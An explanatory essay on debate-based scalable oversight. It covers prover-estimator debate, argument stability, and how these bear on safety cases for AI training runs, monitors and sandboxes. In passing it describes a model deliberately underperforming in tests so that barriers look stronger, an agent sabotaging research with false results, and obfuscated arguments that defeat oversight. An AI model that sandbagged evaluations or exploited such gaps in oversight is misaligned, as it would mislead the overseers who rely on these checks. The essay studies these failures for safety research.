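# Are safety-critical judgments about AI systems stable or knife-edge?

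## What a stable judgment is, and why debate needs one

Scalable oversight is the study of methods for judging AI work that people cannot check unaided. In one of these methods, debate, two AI systems argue over an answer, a judge decides who argued better, and the decisions set the rewards in training. Researchers hope that a person who could never check the whole answer can still settle an argument about it. This fails for some arguments, because a false case can contain a flaw that neither debater can find. The newest debate protocol addresses this problem only when the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in its parts do not overturn its conclusion. It is not yet known whether judgments about the safety of AI systems can be supported by stable arguments.

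One safety-critical judgment is whether a training run may continue. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI holds that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader's scores shape its later behavior. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and concedes that AI developers will find it hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power.

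The technical part of the proposal has three pillars, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*: alignment training, containment and monitoring. A debate about the run could start from three subclaims, that the training tasks do not reward misconduct, that the sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) keeps the model in, and that the monitors would detect misconduct early enough for someone to stop it. Each of these is still far too large for one person to check, so a debater would split it again. The monitoring claim depends on smaller claims about which kinds of misconduct the monitor catches, whether staff answer alerts in time, and whether the run pauses by itself when they do not. After a few more splits, the debate reaches a claim a judge can look up, such as "a member of staff answered Tuesday's alert within the time limit".

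OpenAI's plan has a human counterpart to this. As 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a team member who did not write the safety case looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent report, the training team must respond, and each senior reviewer holds a veto.

### Recursive debate and the flaw nobody can find

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the original game, in which two agents take turns making short statements and a human judges which gave the most true and useful information. In the recursive form, one debater breaks its answer into subclaims and asserts all of them. The opponent picks the subclaim it thinks is false, the first debater breaks that one down, and so on until the disputed claim is small enough to judge directly. With ten subclaims per split and four rounds of splitting, the full argument has 10,000 claims at the bottom, and the judge reads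 only one of them.

This saving matters because a few words can decide whether a long document is acceptable. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, an unelected New York official who drafted laws containing key phrases that gave him enormous power. The legislators who voted for the laws did not notice these phrases. A judge with no legal training could not have found them, but an opponent as skilled as Moses could have pointed them out.

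Debate depends on the opponent being able to point to the flaw in a false argument. An obfuscated argument is a false argument whose flaw neither debater can find, though both know it has one. The standard example uses the Miller-Rabin test, which quickly establishes that a number is composite, meaning that it has smaller factors, without finding any of them. Nobody has an efficient method for factoring the product of two large random primes, and the RSA encryption system relies on this. Suppose a debater claims that such a product is prime. It divides the range of smaller numbers into intervals and asserts, for each interval, that it contains no factor. The opponent has run the test, so it knows that at least one of these assertions is false, but it would have to factor the number to say which. It therefore picks an interval blindly, the first debater divides that interval into smaller ones,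 and the debate almost always ends at a small claim that is true. The judge checks that claim and rules for the debater who said the number was prime.

Barnes and Christiano described the problem in *Debate update* in 2020, after experiments in which people played the debaters. They did not think the prime-number case would cause trouble in a real debate, since the honest side could probably convince a judge that the proof behind the test is much easier to check than a claim about factors. They worried more about physics problems, where they could build false arguments and then not be able to tell them apart from true ones. True arguments can also be long, with a conclusion that depends on almost every step. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says a flaw is unlikely, and another who says there is a flaw but cannot locate it.

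They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for the judge to search for a single flaw, or "robust enough that it is correct unless it has many flaws". They also believed that many important decisions have no argument of either kind. If this is true of decisions about AI safety, debate would be of little help with the decisions where people need it most.

This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes a hypothetical code change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, and its author may not know where they are. A sandbox with thousands of settings, or the safety case that describes it, could have the same problem.

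### Prover-estimator debate

One way to avoid this problem is to give up recursion. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a protocol in which the first debater writes out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge, and the opponent points to a wrong step. No part of the argument stays hidden, but the debater has to write all of it, which for the question about the training run could mean every one of the 10,000 claims.

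*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) keeps the recursion but changes the opponent's job. One debater, the prover, breaks claims down into subclaims. The opponent, called the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true and no longer has to find the flaw. The debate runs as follows.

1. The prover answers the question yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the true answer is yes. A random draw at that probability decides the opening prize, which the prover collects if the draw matches its answer.
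2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. It then breaks the claim into a fixed number of subclaims.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including the probability of each combination of true and false.
4. A random draw from those probabilities settles the subclaims for the moment, and they in turn settle the current claim. If the estimator's new numbers make the claim likelier than its old number did, and the prover had said "too low", the prover gains in proportion to the difference. If the prover named the wrong direction, it loses by the same measure.
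5. The prover picks the subclaim on which it thinks the estimator is most wrong. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for that subclaim, with higher stakes.
6. At the bottom the judge answers the last claim directly, and the payoff depends on how far the estimator's probability was from the judge's answer.

The prover and the estimator play a zero-sum game. Step 4, the consistency check, prevents the estimator from giving a conclusion a low probability while giving high probabilities to everything that supports it.

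With prime numbers, the trick from the previous section now gives the prover almost no advantage. If there are ten intervals and nobody can tell which one hides a factor, the estimator assigns each a probability of about one in ten. The prover has to name a subclaim for which that probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, but it has no better information than the estimator. Similarly, if a sandbox has a hole that nobody can locate, the estimator assigns each part a small chance of failing, and together these chances are enough to defeat the claim that the sandbox holds.

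### Stability

An estimator that may doubt everything a little can also sink arguments that are true. The protocol therefore promises to reward a truthful prover only when its argument tolerates such doubts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the tolerance with a number, rho (ρ), the largest factor by which errors in the subclaims can grow into error in the conclusion. In the July 2026 version of the paper, which corrects a mistake in the original definition, the condition is this. Take the correct answers to the subclaims and corrupt them at random in any way, so long as each single answer is wrong with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

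probability that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε.

If ρ = 2 and each subclaim is wrong 1% of the time, the conclusion is wrong at most 2% of the time. If ρ = 100, the same 1% error rate allows a conclusion that is always wrong, so the bound gives no guarantee.

The words "in any way" make the condition strict, because the bound has to hold whether the errors are independent, all occur together, or are arranged so that exactly one subclaim is wrong every time. It also has to hold at every split the debate might reach, since errors compound on the way up. With ρ = 2, four splits can turn a 1% error at the bottom into 16% at the top. Stability does not fix systematic human error. If judges are reliably wrong about some type of claim, ε is large to begin with, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave this problem to future protocols.

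A calculation with invented numbers shows what goes wrong without stability. The protocol is set for ρ = 2, and the payoffs are scaled so that a truthful prover facing a truthful estimator earns 1. The stakes in the following rounds are 2, 4, 8 and so on. The prover makes a true claim, and the estimator falsely gives it probability 0, which reduces the opening prize to 0.

Suppose the prover's argument really has ρ = 2. To stay consistent with its estimate of 0, the estimator must be wrong by at least 0.5 on some subclaim. The prover pursues that subclaim, and if the estimator now tells the truth, the prover collects 4 × 0.5 = 2. Continuing to lie does not help the estimator, because its error can shrink by at most half each round while the stakes double, so it would have done better to be truthful from the start.

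Suppose instead that the conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims, so ρ is 10, and that each subclaim needs ten more. The estimator claims that exactly one of the ten is false but that it cannot tell which. Each subclaim gets probability 0.9, the conclusion still gets 0, and the consistency check finds nothing wrong. One level down, the estimator spreads its doubt of 0.1 over ten smaller claims, giving each 0.99. If it becomes truthful at the next level, a truthful prover receives 8 × 0.01 = 0.08 when it should have received 1.

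The estimator in this example is lying, but it gives the same numbers an honest estimator would give for an obfuscated argument with one false step in ten. The payoffs do not distinguish the two cases. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that their protocol has to reject unstable arguments, whether they are true or false.

### What instability costs

Only the first of the paper's two guarantees, completeness, depends on stability. Completeness means that a truthful prover can win. It holds against any estimator, however powerful, if the prover has a stable way to break the question down and can answer every subclaim that comes up. One stable breakdown is enough, even if many unstable ones exist. Soundness means that a dishonest prover cannot win on average. In the units above, the prover's average payoff is at most the share of questions it answers correctly, plus a small term that the estimator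 can shrink with more computation. Because soundness does not require stability, Brown-Cohen and Irving say that stability is necessary for usefulness but not for safety.

Training can also go faster when ρ is low. Suppose ordinary recursive debate runs for four rounds, with ten subclaims per split. An opponent that picks subclaims at random then needs on the order of 10,000 debates to catch one flaw. Prover-estimator debate needs on the order of ρ⁴ debates, which is 16 for ρ = 2.

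The soundness guarantee is an average over many questions and does not certify any particular verdict. It also requires that the estimator be able to draw on the same abilities as the prover. In the discussion under the 2025 post, Irving accepted that a much stronger prover could make arguments that the estimator has no defense against. And the proof shows only that a good enough estimator exists. It constructs one using the true answers at every step, so nobody can run the construction, and the bound on the estimator's size grows about eightfold with each subclaim added to a split. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find such an estimator, and Jacob Pfau asked in the same discussion whether an existence result might be too weak to matter in practice.

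Barnes had a different reservation in the same thread. She admired the mathematics but did not think it should much change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments, because the new protocol does not handle the examples in her original post. She had always seen the difficulty as one of completeness, since a judge can get soundness by refusing every argument that might be obfuscated. The protocol does seem to treat unstable arguments this way. Its advance is to show that the judge needs to refuse only those, and that stable arguments can win without anyone writing them out in full.

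Whether "usefulness, not safety" is the right label also depends on what people do when they have no verdict, which the theorem doesn't cover. If they stop a training run when its safety is unproven, rejecting a true argument that it is safe costs time and money. But a prover may also argue, truthfully, that a run is dangerous, and it will lose that debate too if its only argument is unstable. If people continue the run by default, losing that warning reduces safety.

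OpenAI's practice in August 2026 leaned towards stopping. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that the company would keep its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until there was more evidence of alignment, and that its stricter security standards had caused significant costs and delays to research.

### Two meanings of knife-edge

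A judgment is knife-edge if errors of ordinary size could reverse it. A judgment can be knife-edge in two ways, and people tend to use the same word for both.

Sometimes the answer itself is close to a threshold, the level of risk or capability at which the verdict changes. The margin, the distance between the measurement and the threshold, is then small, and arguing more skillfully won't widen it. For example, if a bare majority of studies finds that a drug works, a few flawed studies could overturn that majority, however carefully someone presents the evidence.

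Capability thresholds can produce the same situation. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes an OpenAI proposal that companies prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability. The levels would be based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, and on other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories. This hardly matters for a model far from a threshold, but when a model is close to one, the way a laboratory computes perplexity could decide which side the model is on.

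In other cases the answer is clear, but the only available arguments for it are delicate. A long mathematical proof can establish its theorem beyond doubt, yet it would fail if any step were wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking such claims with proof-checking software and keeping debate for fuzzier ones, which they hope will more often rest on many pieces of evidence. Barnes gave the harder example of a model that learns to translate without seeing any texts paired with their translations. The model may translate correctly but have no compact, stable argument that it does.

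A question near a threshold needs better measurement or a wider safety margin, while a clear question with a fragile argument needs another argument, perhaps one that draws on separate sources of evidence. The two cases are easy to confuse from outside because in both, careful reviewers disagree and the verdict changes when someone revises a detail.

### A behavior, a training run, a deployment

The question "Is this acceptably safe?" can be about a single behavior, a training run or a deployment, and the answer may be stable for one but not another.

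A judgment about a single behavior has the narrowest scope and is made in the least time. Help Net Security described OpenAI's rules for when its monitors flag a sequence of actions as a likely breach of a critical security boundary. Staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false positive. If they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity.

Judging a training run means judging many behaviors at once, including some that have not happened yet. A record of past conduct cannot settle the question, so the argument has to rely on the safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company depends mostly on sandboxing and monitoring at this stage because it cannot yet rely on the model's alignment. A debate over the run would therefore depend largely on subclaims about computer security and alerts.

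*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines deployment as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks. OpenAI requires a separate safety review before a model moves from research to use by its own employees, and another before it goes to outside customers. As access widens, safety depends more on alignment and system-level controls, so a safety case that was good enough for the training run is not enough for deployment. OpenAI cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

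## How the form of a safety argument sets its stability

The value of ρ for a safety case depends on how the conclusion combines the subclaims and on how many of them are true. It doesn't depend on the subject of the argument, so a debater with only the outline of a safety case can calculate how stable it will be if the evidence turns out as hoped. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that works in two thirds of its trials, for which ρ is 4. The other values below follow from their definition by arithmetic.

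### Arguments that count subclaims

Many arguments have the form "the conclusion holds if at least k of these subclaims hold". Suppose that t of the subclaims really do hold. A judge then has to be wrong about t − k + 1 of them at the same time before the conclusion changes. If the judge is wrong about each one with probability at most ε, the average number of mistakes is at most t × ε. The mistakes do the most damage when they always come in groups of exactly t − k + 1, because then none of them goes to waste. The conclusion is therefore wrong with probability at most t × ε / (t − k + 1), which gives

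ρ = t / (t − k + 1).

Suppose the three subclaims about a training run's tasks, sandbox and monitors are all true, and a judge has a 5% chance of being wrong about each. If the run is safe only when all three hold, ρ is 3 and the judge's conclusion could be wrong up to 15% of the time. If any two are enough, ρ is 1.5 and the maximum is 7.5%. If any one is enough, ρ is 1 and the maximum is 5%.

The developer cannot simply pick the most convenient version, because whether the sandbox would be enough by itself depends on the sandbox and the model. A judge could be wrong about that too.

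A safety case that lists its hazards and claims to control every one of them has the least favorable form. With q hazards, ρ is q. If there are ten hazards and a 5% chance of error on each, the conclusion's chance of error can be as high as 50%. It reaches 50% when no two errors occur together.

A verdict that a system is unsafe can be much more stable. If one breach makes the system unsafe and someone demonstrates one, then k and t are both 1, and so is ρ. A 5% chance that the demonstration is mistaken becomes a 5% chance that the verdict is mistaken. A second demonstration does not bring ρ below 1, since the same mistake could affect both. The demonstration may break down into smaller claims, such as that the model left the sandbox, that the sandbox had its normal settings, and that nobody had told the model to leave. If all three must be true, ρ at that split is 3, which is still low compared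 with the ρ of a safety case that covers dozens of hazards.

Debate could therefore reward a truthful warning more easily than a truthful reassurance about the same system, as long as the warning is based on something that happened. A warning that many small weaknesses add up to an unacceptable risk doesn't have this advantage, and its stability depends on how far the total is above the threshold.

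The drug example is an argument from a majority of the evidence. Suppose that there are 12 trials, that the drug worked in 8 of them, and that the verdict requires more than half. Two mistaken results would bring the count down to 6 of 12, so ρ is 8/2 = 4. In general, if a share s of the evidence really supports the conclusion, then

ρ = s / (s − 1/2).

| Share of the evidence in favor | ρ | Highest chance of a wrong conclusion if each piece has a 2% chance of being wrong |
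|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 4% |
| 90% | 2.25 | 4.5% |
| Two thirds | 4 | 8% |
| 55% | 11 | 22% |
| 51% | 51 | 100% |

The formula for ρ does not include the number of pieces of evidence, so twelve thousand trials with two thirds in favor have the same ρ as twelve trials with the same split. People normally trust a larger body of evidence more because they expect separate errors to cancel out, but ρ is defined without that assumption. A single mistake in how a field measures outcomes could affect a thousand trials as easily as ten.

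The formula also connects the two meanings of "knife-edge". The denominator, t − k + 1, is the number of simultaneous mistakes needed to overturn the conclusion. It is small compared with t when the evidence is almost evenly divided, and it is 1 when the answer is perfectly clear but the argument needs every step.

### Two barriers on every path

Engineers usually deal with the weakness of long lists of requirements by adding backups. For example, a safety case might identify ten threat paths, or ways a model could cause serious harm. Each path has two barriers, such as a network filter and a monitor. Either barrier alone would stop the model, so the system is safe if every path has at least one working barrier. Suppose all 20 barriers work, and a judge has a 5% chance of being wrong about each one.

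The errors could consist of ten possible mistakes, one for each path, each with a 5% chance and no two ever happening together. Each mistake is to misjudge both barriers on its path. Each barrier is still misjudged only 5% of the time, as the condition allows. But one of the ten mistakes happens half of the time, and each of them reverses the verdict. The verdict can therefore flip with probability 0.5, and ρ is 10.

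If the errors are instead independent, the chance of misjudging both barriers on a given path is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and the chance of doing so on at least one of ten paths is about 0.025.

ρ is 10 whether each path has one, two or three barriers, and in each case the verdict could flip with probability 0.5. When errors are independent, though, the chance of a wrong verdict is about 0.40 with one barrier per path, 0.025 with two and 0.00125 with three. The whole benefit of redundancy therefore depends on the errors being independent.

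Even a small amount of shared error removes much of the benefit. If a tenth of the errors about each barrier come from a cause that affects both barriers on the path, and the rest are independent, the chance of a wrong verdict rises from 0.025 to about 0.07. If half come from a shared cause, it rises to about 0.23.

Errors shared by different paths do less harm than errors shared by the two barriers on one path. If a single mistake affected all 20 barriers at once, the verdict would be wrong only 5% of the time. The danger comes when the two barriers on a path fail together but different paths fail at different times.

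To claim the benefit, the developer would have to show that if the judge is wrong about one barrier on a path, the judge is unlikely to be wrong about the other. If c is the probability of the second error given the first, the chance of a wrong verdict is at most 10 × 0.05 × c, or c/2. Keeping this bound below 5% requires c to be below 10% on every path.

The judgments about the barriers need to be independent, as well as the barriers themselves. A filter and a monitor can have no hardware or code in common but still be tested by the same team, which made the same wrong assumption about what the model could do when testing each one. A model that deliberately underperformed in the tests could also make both barriers look stronger than they are. Using different test teams with different methods would help, as would a record of cases in which one barrier failed and the other held.

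*Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes this danger more generally. An AI system could make people overconfident by offering many pieces of evidence that look independent but come from the same source. AISI adds that human judges' biases are highly correlated over time and across judges, so judges may agree because they share a bias.

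Some designs do lower ρ. If the system could survive the loss of any four of its 20 barriers, ρ would be 20/5 = 4. That margin would help wherever a failure happened, while a backup on one path does not protect the other nine. Rearranging the argument is not enough. A prover could say that the system is safe because either all the filters work or all the monitors work, and ρ at that split is only 1. But the claim that all the filters work depends on ten smaller claims, so ρ is 10 again one level down.

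The argument also has a subclaim with no backup, that the ten paths are the only ones. If the judge has a 5% chance of being wrong about this, ρ rises from 10 to 11. With independent errors, the chance of a wrong verdict rises from 0.025 to about 0.07, so this one subclaim contributes more error than all 20 barriers combined.

AISI expects most arguments in practice to contain at least one unstable point. A debater may have to restate the problem in more detail before presenting any evidence, and a mistake in the restatement could ruin everything that follows. The theorems about prover-estimator debate treat these unstable points as known to everyone, including the estimator, which AISI calls unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. AISI hopes for a proof that avoiding deliberate mistakes takes less stability than avoiding all mistakes, since an accidental gap in a list of threats usually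 does less harm than a deliberate one.

### The correction of July 2026

Brown-Cohen and colleagues originally had a way to turn independent evidence into stability. The June 2025 version of their paper defined stability with conditional probabilities. A judge's chance of being wrong about each subclaim had to be less than ε, whatever the answers to the earlier subclaims. This ruled out errors that come in groups. Even after being wrong about four subclaims, a judge would have less than an ε chance of being wrong about the fifth.

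Under this definition, an argument could reduce error between its subclaims and its conclusion. The main theorem required ρ to be one half, so that an error of 10% in the subclaims led to an error of at most 5% in the conclusion. To show that such arguments exist, the paper used a majority vote, which John von Neumann had used in the 1950s to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. For every question a human judge had to answer, the prover would find many separate pieces of evidence, and the majority would decide. Each piece had to be very likely to agree with the truth, regardless of whether the other pieces did.

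The 2025 version gives two warnings about this construction. First, asking the judges more questions cannot establish that the pieces of evidence are independent, so that knowledge has to come from somewhere else. Second, when the construction uses a majority vote, its safety depends on independence as well as its usefulness. If the pieces of evidence have a hidden common source, the vote can change the question into one with a different answer, and the debate then rewards the wrong answer.

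In July 2026 Brown-Cohen and colleagues reported an error in the main theorem. The new version limits only the chance of error on each subclaim taken by itself (the marginal probability). The paper no longer includes the majority-vote construction.

Marginal probabilities matter because of how the protocol rewards the debaters. The estimator need not treat the subclaims as independent. It can say that three subclaims are each 90% likely and that, when one is false, another usually is too. The prover can pursue only one subclaim, and if all of them are true, it can show an average error of only 10% on whichever one it picks, regardless of the correlations the estimator claims.

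The change affects the example that Brown-Cohen and Irving used in June 2025 to explain stability. They wrote that the prover needs an argument where an estimator who gives each subclaim 90% probability should give the main claim, say, 95%. A majority vote over three independent pieces of evidence meets this requirement. The vote is right if at least two pieces are right, which happens with probability 0.729 + 0.243, or about 97%.

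Now suppose the estimator assigns a 5% chance to each pair of the three pieces both being wrong, with no overlap between these cases. Each piece is in two of the pairs, so it is still 90% likely. But the majority is wrong in all three cases, so the conclusion is only 85% likely and ρ is 1.5. Adding more evidence makes this worse, since ρ approaches 2 and the guarantee falls towards 80% as the number of pieces grows.

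Rearranging the argument could not restore the 95%. Every argument has some set of subclaims that would reverse the conclusion if they were all wrong. If the judge is wrong about exactly that set with probability ε, the conclusion is also wrong with probability ε, so ρ is never below 1. An estimator that gives each subclaim 90% can always assign the conclusion a probability of at most 90% without contradicting itself.

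Independent evidence can still help, but only by lowering ε. Suppose the prover in the barrier example made a subclaim for each of ten paths that its two barriers would not both fail. If judges could settle each subclaim with an error of 0.25%, the conclusion would be wrong at most 2.5% of the time, even with ρ at 10. This requires someone to judge the two barriers together. If the debate broke each subclaim into separate claims about each barrier, the estimator could again doubt both at once.

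The correction does not affect soundness, but it removes the only general result about which questions have stable arguments. In 2025 a developer could hope to show that an argument was stable by collecting enough independent evidence. Since July 2026 developers have had to calculate ρ for each argument, and a high value is a problem because it multiplies over the rounds of a debate.

The new ρ is what complexity theorists already called fractional block sensitivity. A set of subclaims is a sensitive block if reversing all of them would reverse the conclusion. If each sensitive block is given a weight, and the blocks containing any one subclaim may not have a total weight above 1, then the largest total weight possible is the fractional block sensitivity. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that an argument is ρ-stable exactly when this number is at most ρ. Multiplied by ε, each block's weight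 is the probability the estimator gives to exactly those subclaims being wrong together. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) uses a pair of matching optimization problems to derive a second description of the same number, as the least total weight one can spread over the subclaims so that every sensitive block receives at least 1.

In the barrier example, giving each of the 20 barriers a weight of one half makes the weights of every pair on a path add up to 1. All the weights together add up to 10, which confirms that ρ is at most 10. *Separating QMA from the QCMA Hierarchy via a Switching Lemma for Polynomials* (2026), a paper on quantum proofs, extends both descriptions to conclusions that are numbers between 0 and 1. Such conclusions are closer to that of a safety case that ends in an estimate of risk.

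### Exact questions and fuzzy questions

Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that most questions are either exact, so that proof-checking software can settle them, or fuzzy, with stable arguments built from many imperfect pieces of evidence. A proof that needs all of its thousand steps has a ρ of 1,000, but a computer can check every step if the proof is written in a language such as Lean. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that in a fuzzy field, an argument that collapses after a tiny change in one probability is unreliable anyway. Researchers who combine the results of many studies already test for this by leaving out one study at a time to see whether the conclusion changes.

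Their example of a fuzzy question is whether a large piece of code does what it should. The prover supplies many tests, and the estimator can doubt that any single test is decisive but still accept that, given all of them, the code probably works.

Safety cases have features of both classes. In the barrier example, every judgment about a barrier is fuzzy. No proof checker can establish, for instance, that a monitor would notice an unfamiliar kind of misconduct. But the requirement that all ten paths be closed is as strict as a step in a proof.

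If a computer could verify one barrier on each of seven paths, mistakes about the other barriers on those paths would no longer matter, and the worst-case chance of a wrong verdict would drop from 0.5 to 0.15. The remaining doubt would be whether the formal descriptions of those seven barriers matched the real barriers.

In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Thomas Kwa asked for an example of a claim that might have no stable argument. Barnes replied that the definition excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a conjunctive argument, where every part has to be right. She meant the 2025 definition, which required the error in the conclusion to be smaller than the largest error in the subclaims. The new definition allows conjunctive arguments, but those with more parts have a higher ρ. An argument with two parts has a ρ of 2, which is manageable in a debate,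 but one with 50 parts has a ρ of 50.

This matters because true arguments often depend on every one of their claims holding. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments about physics problems, they found that the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a small claim to side with the honest debater. They thought this was probably too demanding.

Barnes also pointed out that stability trades off against compactness (how short an argument is). A prover can make a claim more secure by supplying more evidence, but each new piece may need an argument of its own. If every claim had 20 pieces of evidence, four rounds of splitting would produce 160,000 claims at the bottom. Barnes thinks the important factor is how quickly the judge gains evidence about which debater is dishonest as the debate moves through the argument.

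Keeping an argument compact is difficult because an AI system may reason in much larger steps than people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* shows that an argument that is short in the system's own terms can become so long in human terms that the system could not feasibly write it out. Human experts have a similar problem. Barnes and Christiano suspect that experts are entitled to 90% confidence far more often than they can write down an argument that would justify it to a layperson. Experts have concepts that shorten the argument, and their trust in those concepts may come from long experience that is hard to break into steps.

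Barnes's example, taken from Christiano, of a model that learns to translate without paired texts shows the same difficulty. To defend its translation of a single word, the model would have to cite many passages containing that word. Each passage is only weak evidence, and its meaning depends on other words whose translations are equally open to dispute. The pieces of evidence are therefore not independent, and no short argument sums them up. A model that correctly recognizes the early signs of deception in another model's behavior could be in the same position.

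She thought the question was still open. She wrote that such counterexamples are easy to find but may be fairly rare. The honest debaters in her experiments may also have used the wrong tactics, and could perhaps have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence.

She also described a different solution, a protocol for telling whether the debaters would know where to look if an argument had a flaw. In the prime-number case, debaters who know mathematics can quickly see whether a step in the proof behind the test is right, but nobody can say which interval contains a factor. A judge who could tell these cases apart could trust some large, unstable arguments.

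Irving added a third condition to Barnes's two, that the prover must know the correct answer to every subclaim it might have to defend. Without this condition, he said, one could make almost any question stable by encoding the facts of the problem as a polynomial, a formula that can be evaluated at a huge number of points. Two different polynomials of low degree disagree at almost all points, so a single false fact would change the value at almost every point, and each point would count as a separate piece of evidence. But computing the value at one point can require adding up all the facts in the problem, which is more than the prover can do, so the argument would be stable in form but nobody could answer its subclaims.

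This condition is hard for safety cases to meet. The claim "The model will not sabotage its work after deployment" might break down into a hundred predictions about particular situations, with the verdict requiring only that most of them be true. If 90% of them are true, ρ is 2.25, but that doesn't help if the prover doesn't know how the model would behave in those situations.

Jacob Pfau asked how often people could find stable arguments in practice, and proposed a test. The debaters read a textbook proof that the judge cannot see and argue over whether the textbook uses one particular theorem to prove another. The dishonest debater can avoid saying anything false about mathematics by presenting a different correct proof. The honest debater has to argue that the textbook's author would have found one proof more natural than the other. Pfau described this as a question of research taste and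 did not know what independent evidence for it would look like.

He chose the problem as a stand-in for research advice, such as which experiment to run next to test a debate protocol. Developers face the same kind of question when they decide which evaluation of a new model to run first. A dishonest debater could defend a weak evaluation with only true reasons, and the judge would have to decide whether an experienced researcher would have chosen a different one.

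## How many judgments must be stable, and why some sit near the threshold

A developer who trains models by debate needs stable arguments for enough questions about an AI system, though not for all of them. How many is enough depends on ρ and on how often the arguments split.

### What "typically stable" has to mean

Brown-Cohen and colleagues guarantee a truthful prover an average payoff of at least

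1 / ρ^(d+1)

on any question for which it has a ρ-stable argument and knows the answers to the subclaims. Here d is the number of times the argument splits, and the scale is one on which a debater can win or lose at most 1 at the judge's final check. The payoff is small because the stakes grow by a factor of ρ in every round, so the opening prize has to start low. With three splits, the guaranteed payoff is 1/16 when ρ is 2 and 1/256 when ρ is 4.

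When each question is considered separately, the protocol tolerates a lot of instability. Suppose that 10% of the questions lack a stable argument and that another 10% have subclaims the prover cannot answer. The paper's main theorem still guarantees a truthful prover its payoff on at least 80% of the questions, but it doesn't cover the other 20%, where the prover might lose heavily.

Those losses matter because training rewards a prover for its average result over all the questions. A further theorem deals with the average. It assumes that training has come close to an equilibrium in which the estimator responds to the prover as well as it can, and the prover cannot do much better given those responses. The prover then answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, provided that the share without a stable argument is at most

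ε / ρ^(d+1).

With ε = 0.01, the prover is right more than 95% of the time, and the table shows how many unstable questions the developer can tolerate when arguments split three times.

| ρ | Guaranteed payoff | Unstable questions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/16 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 3 | 1/81 | 1 in 8,100 |
| 4 | 1/256 | 1 in 25,600 |
| 10 | 1/10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

These numbers are small because a truthful prover earns little on a stable question and could lose a lot on an unstable one. At ρ = 2 it earns 1/16 per question, or 100 over 1,600 questions. The proof allows for a loss of about 1 on each unstable question, so one such question among the 1,600 could reduce the prover's earnings by 1%. A prover that answers 1% of the questions wrongly also loses about 1% of its earnings. If unstable questions were much more common than this, the losses from them would hide the advantage of telling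 the truth.

The rest of the theorem's 5% consists of 1% for questions with subclaims the prover cannot answer, 1% for the estimator's limited computing power, and 2% for training that only gets near the equilibrium.

The condition is sufficient, but nobody has shown that it is necessary. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether a different protocol could do without stability. The payoff rules suggest that even their own protocol could tolerate some instability. A prover may call all the estimator's probabilities "about right" and then neither gain nor lose anything after the opening prize. If a truthful prover could recognize the questions for which it had no good argument, it could respond this way and give up at most 1/16 on each. Sixteen unstable questions in 1,600 would then reduce its payoff by no more than one does in the proof, so the developer could tolerate one in a hundred.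 The difficulty is that the prover has to know which questions these are.

Both theorems also apply to a particular mix of questions, which the developer chooses. If one training question in 2,000 is about safety and the rest are about ordinary programming, every safety question could be unstable and the condition for ρ = 2 would still hold. The prover could also get every safety question wrong and still meet the guarantee of 95% correct answers. "Typically stable" therefore has to mean stable for typical safety questions. A developer who trains only on safety questions has to meet the 1-in-1,600 limit with much harder material.

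A developer can tell from the prover's average payoff whether training has worked, without knowing the share of stable questions in advance. At ρ = 2, a prover that is right 95% of the time can earn at most 0.059 per question against a good estimator, apart from a small error term, while a prover that is always right earns 0.0625. At ρ = 4, the gap shrinks from 0.003 to 0.0002. If payoffs vary equally from debate to debate in both cases, detecting the smaller gap takes 256 times as many debates. The theorem's bound on the size of the estimator also grows by a factor of 256.

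### The blank box in a safety case

The clearest statement of how little is known about the stable share comes from a paper by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), a team at the UK AI Security Institute that includes Irving. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* outlines the safety argument a company might one day make for an AI agent that does research inside the company and could sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The agent would learn honesty through prover-estimator debate and continue training after deployment.

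The argument uses an imaginary procedure, M, which would write out every possible argument and counterargument about a question and ask a simulated human judge about each of them. Running M would take far too much computation, and debate is meant to reach the same answers with far less. Since training only gets near an equilibrium, debate will reproduce M with small errors. The safety case therefore needs the stability assumption, which is that M gives true answers on most tasks even after small disturbances.

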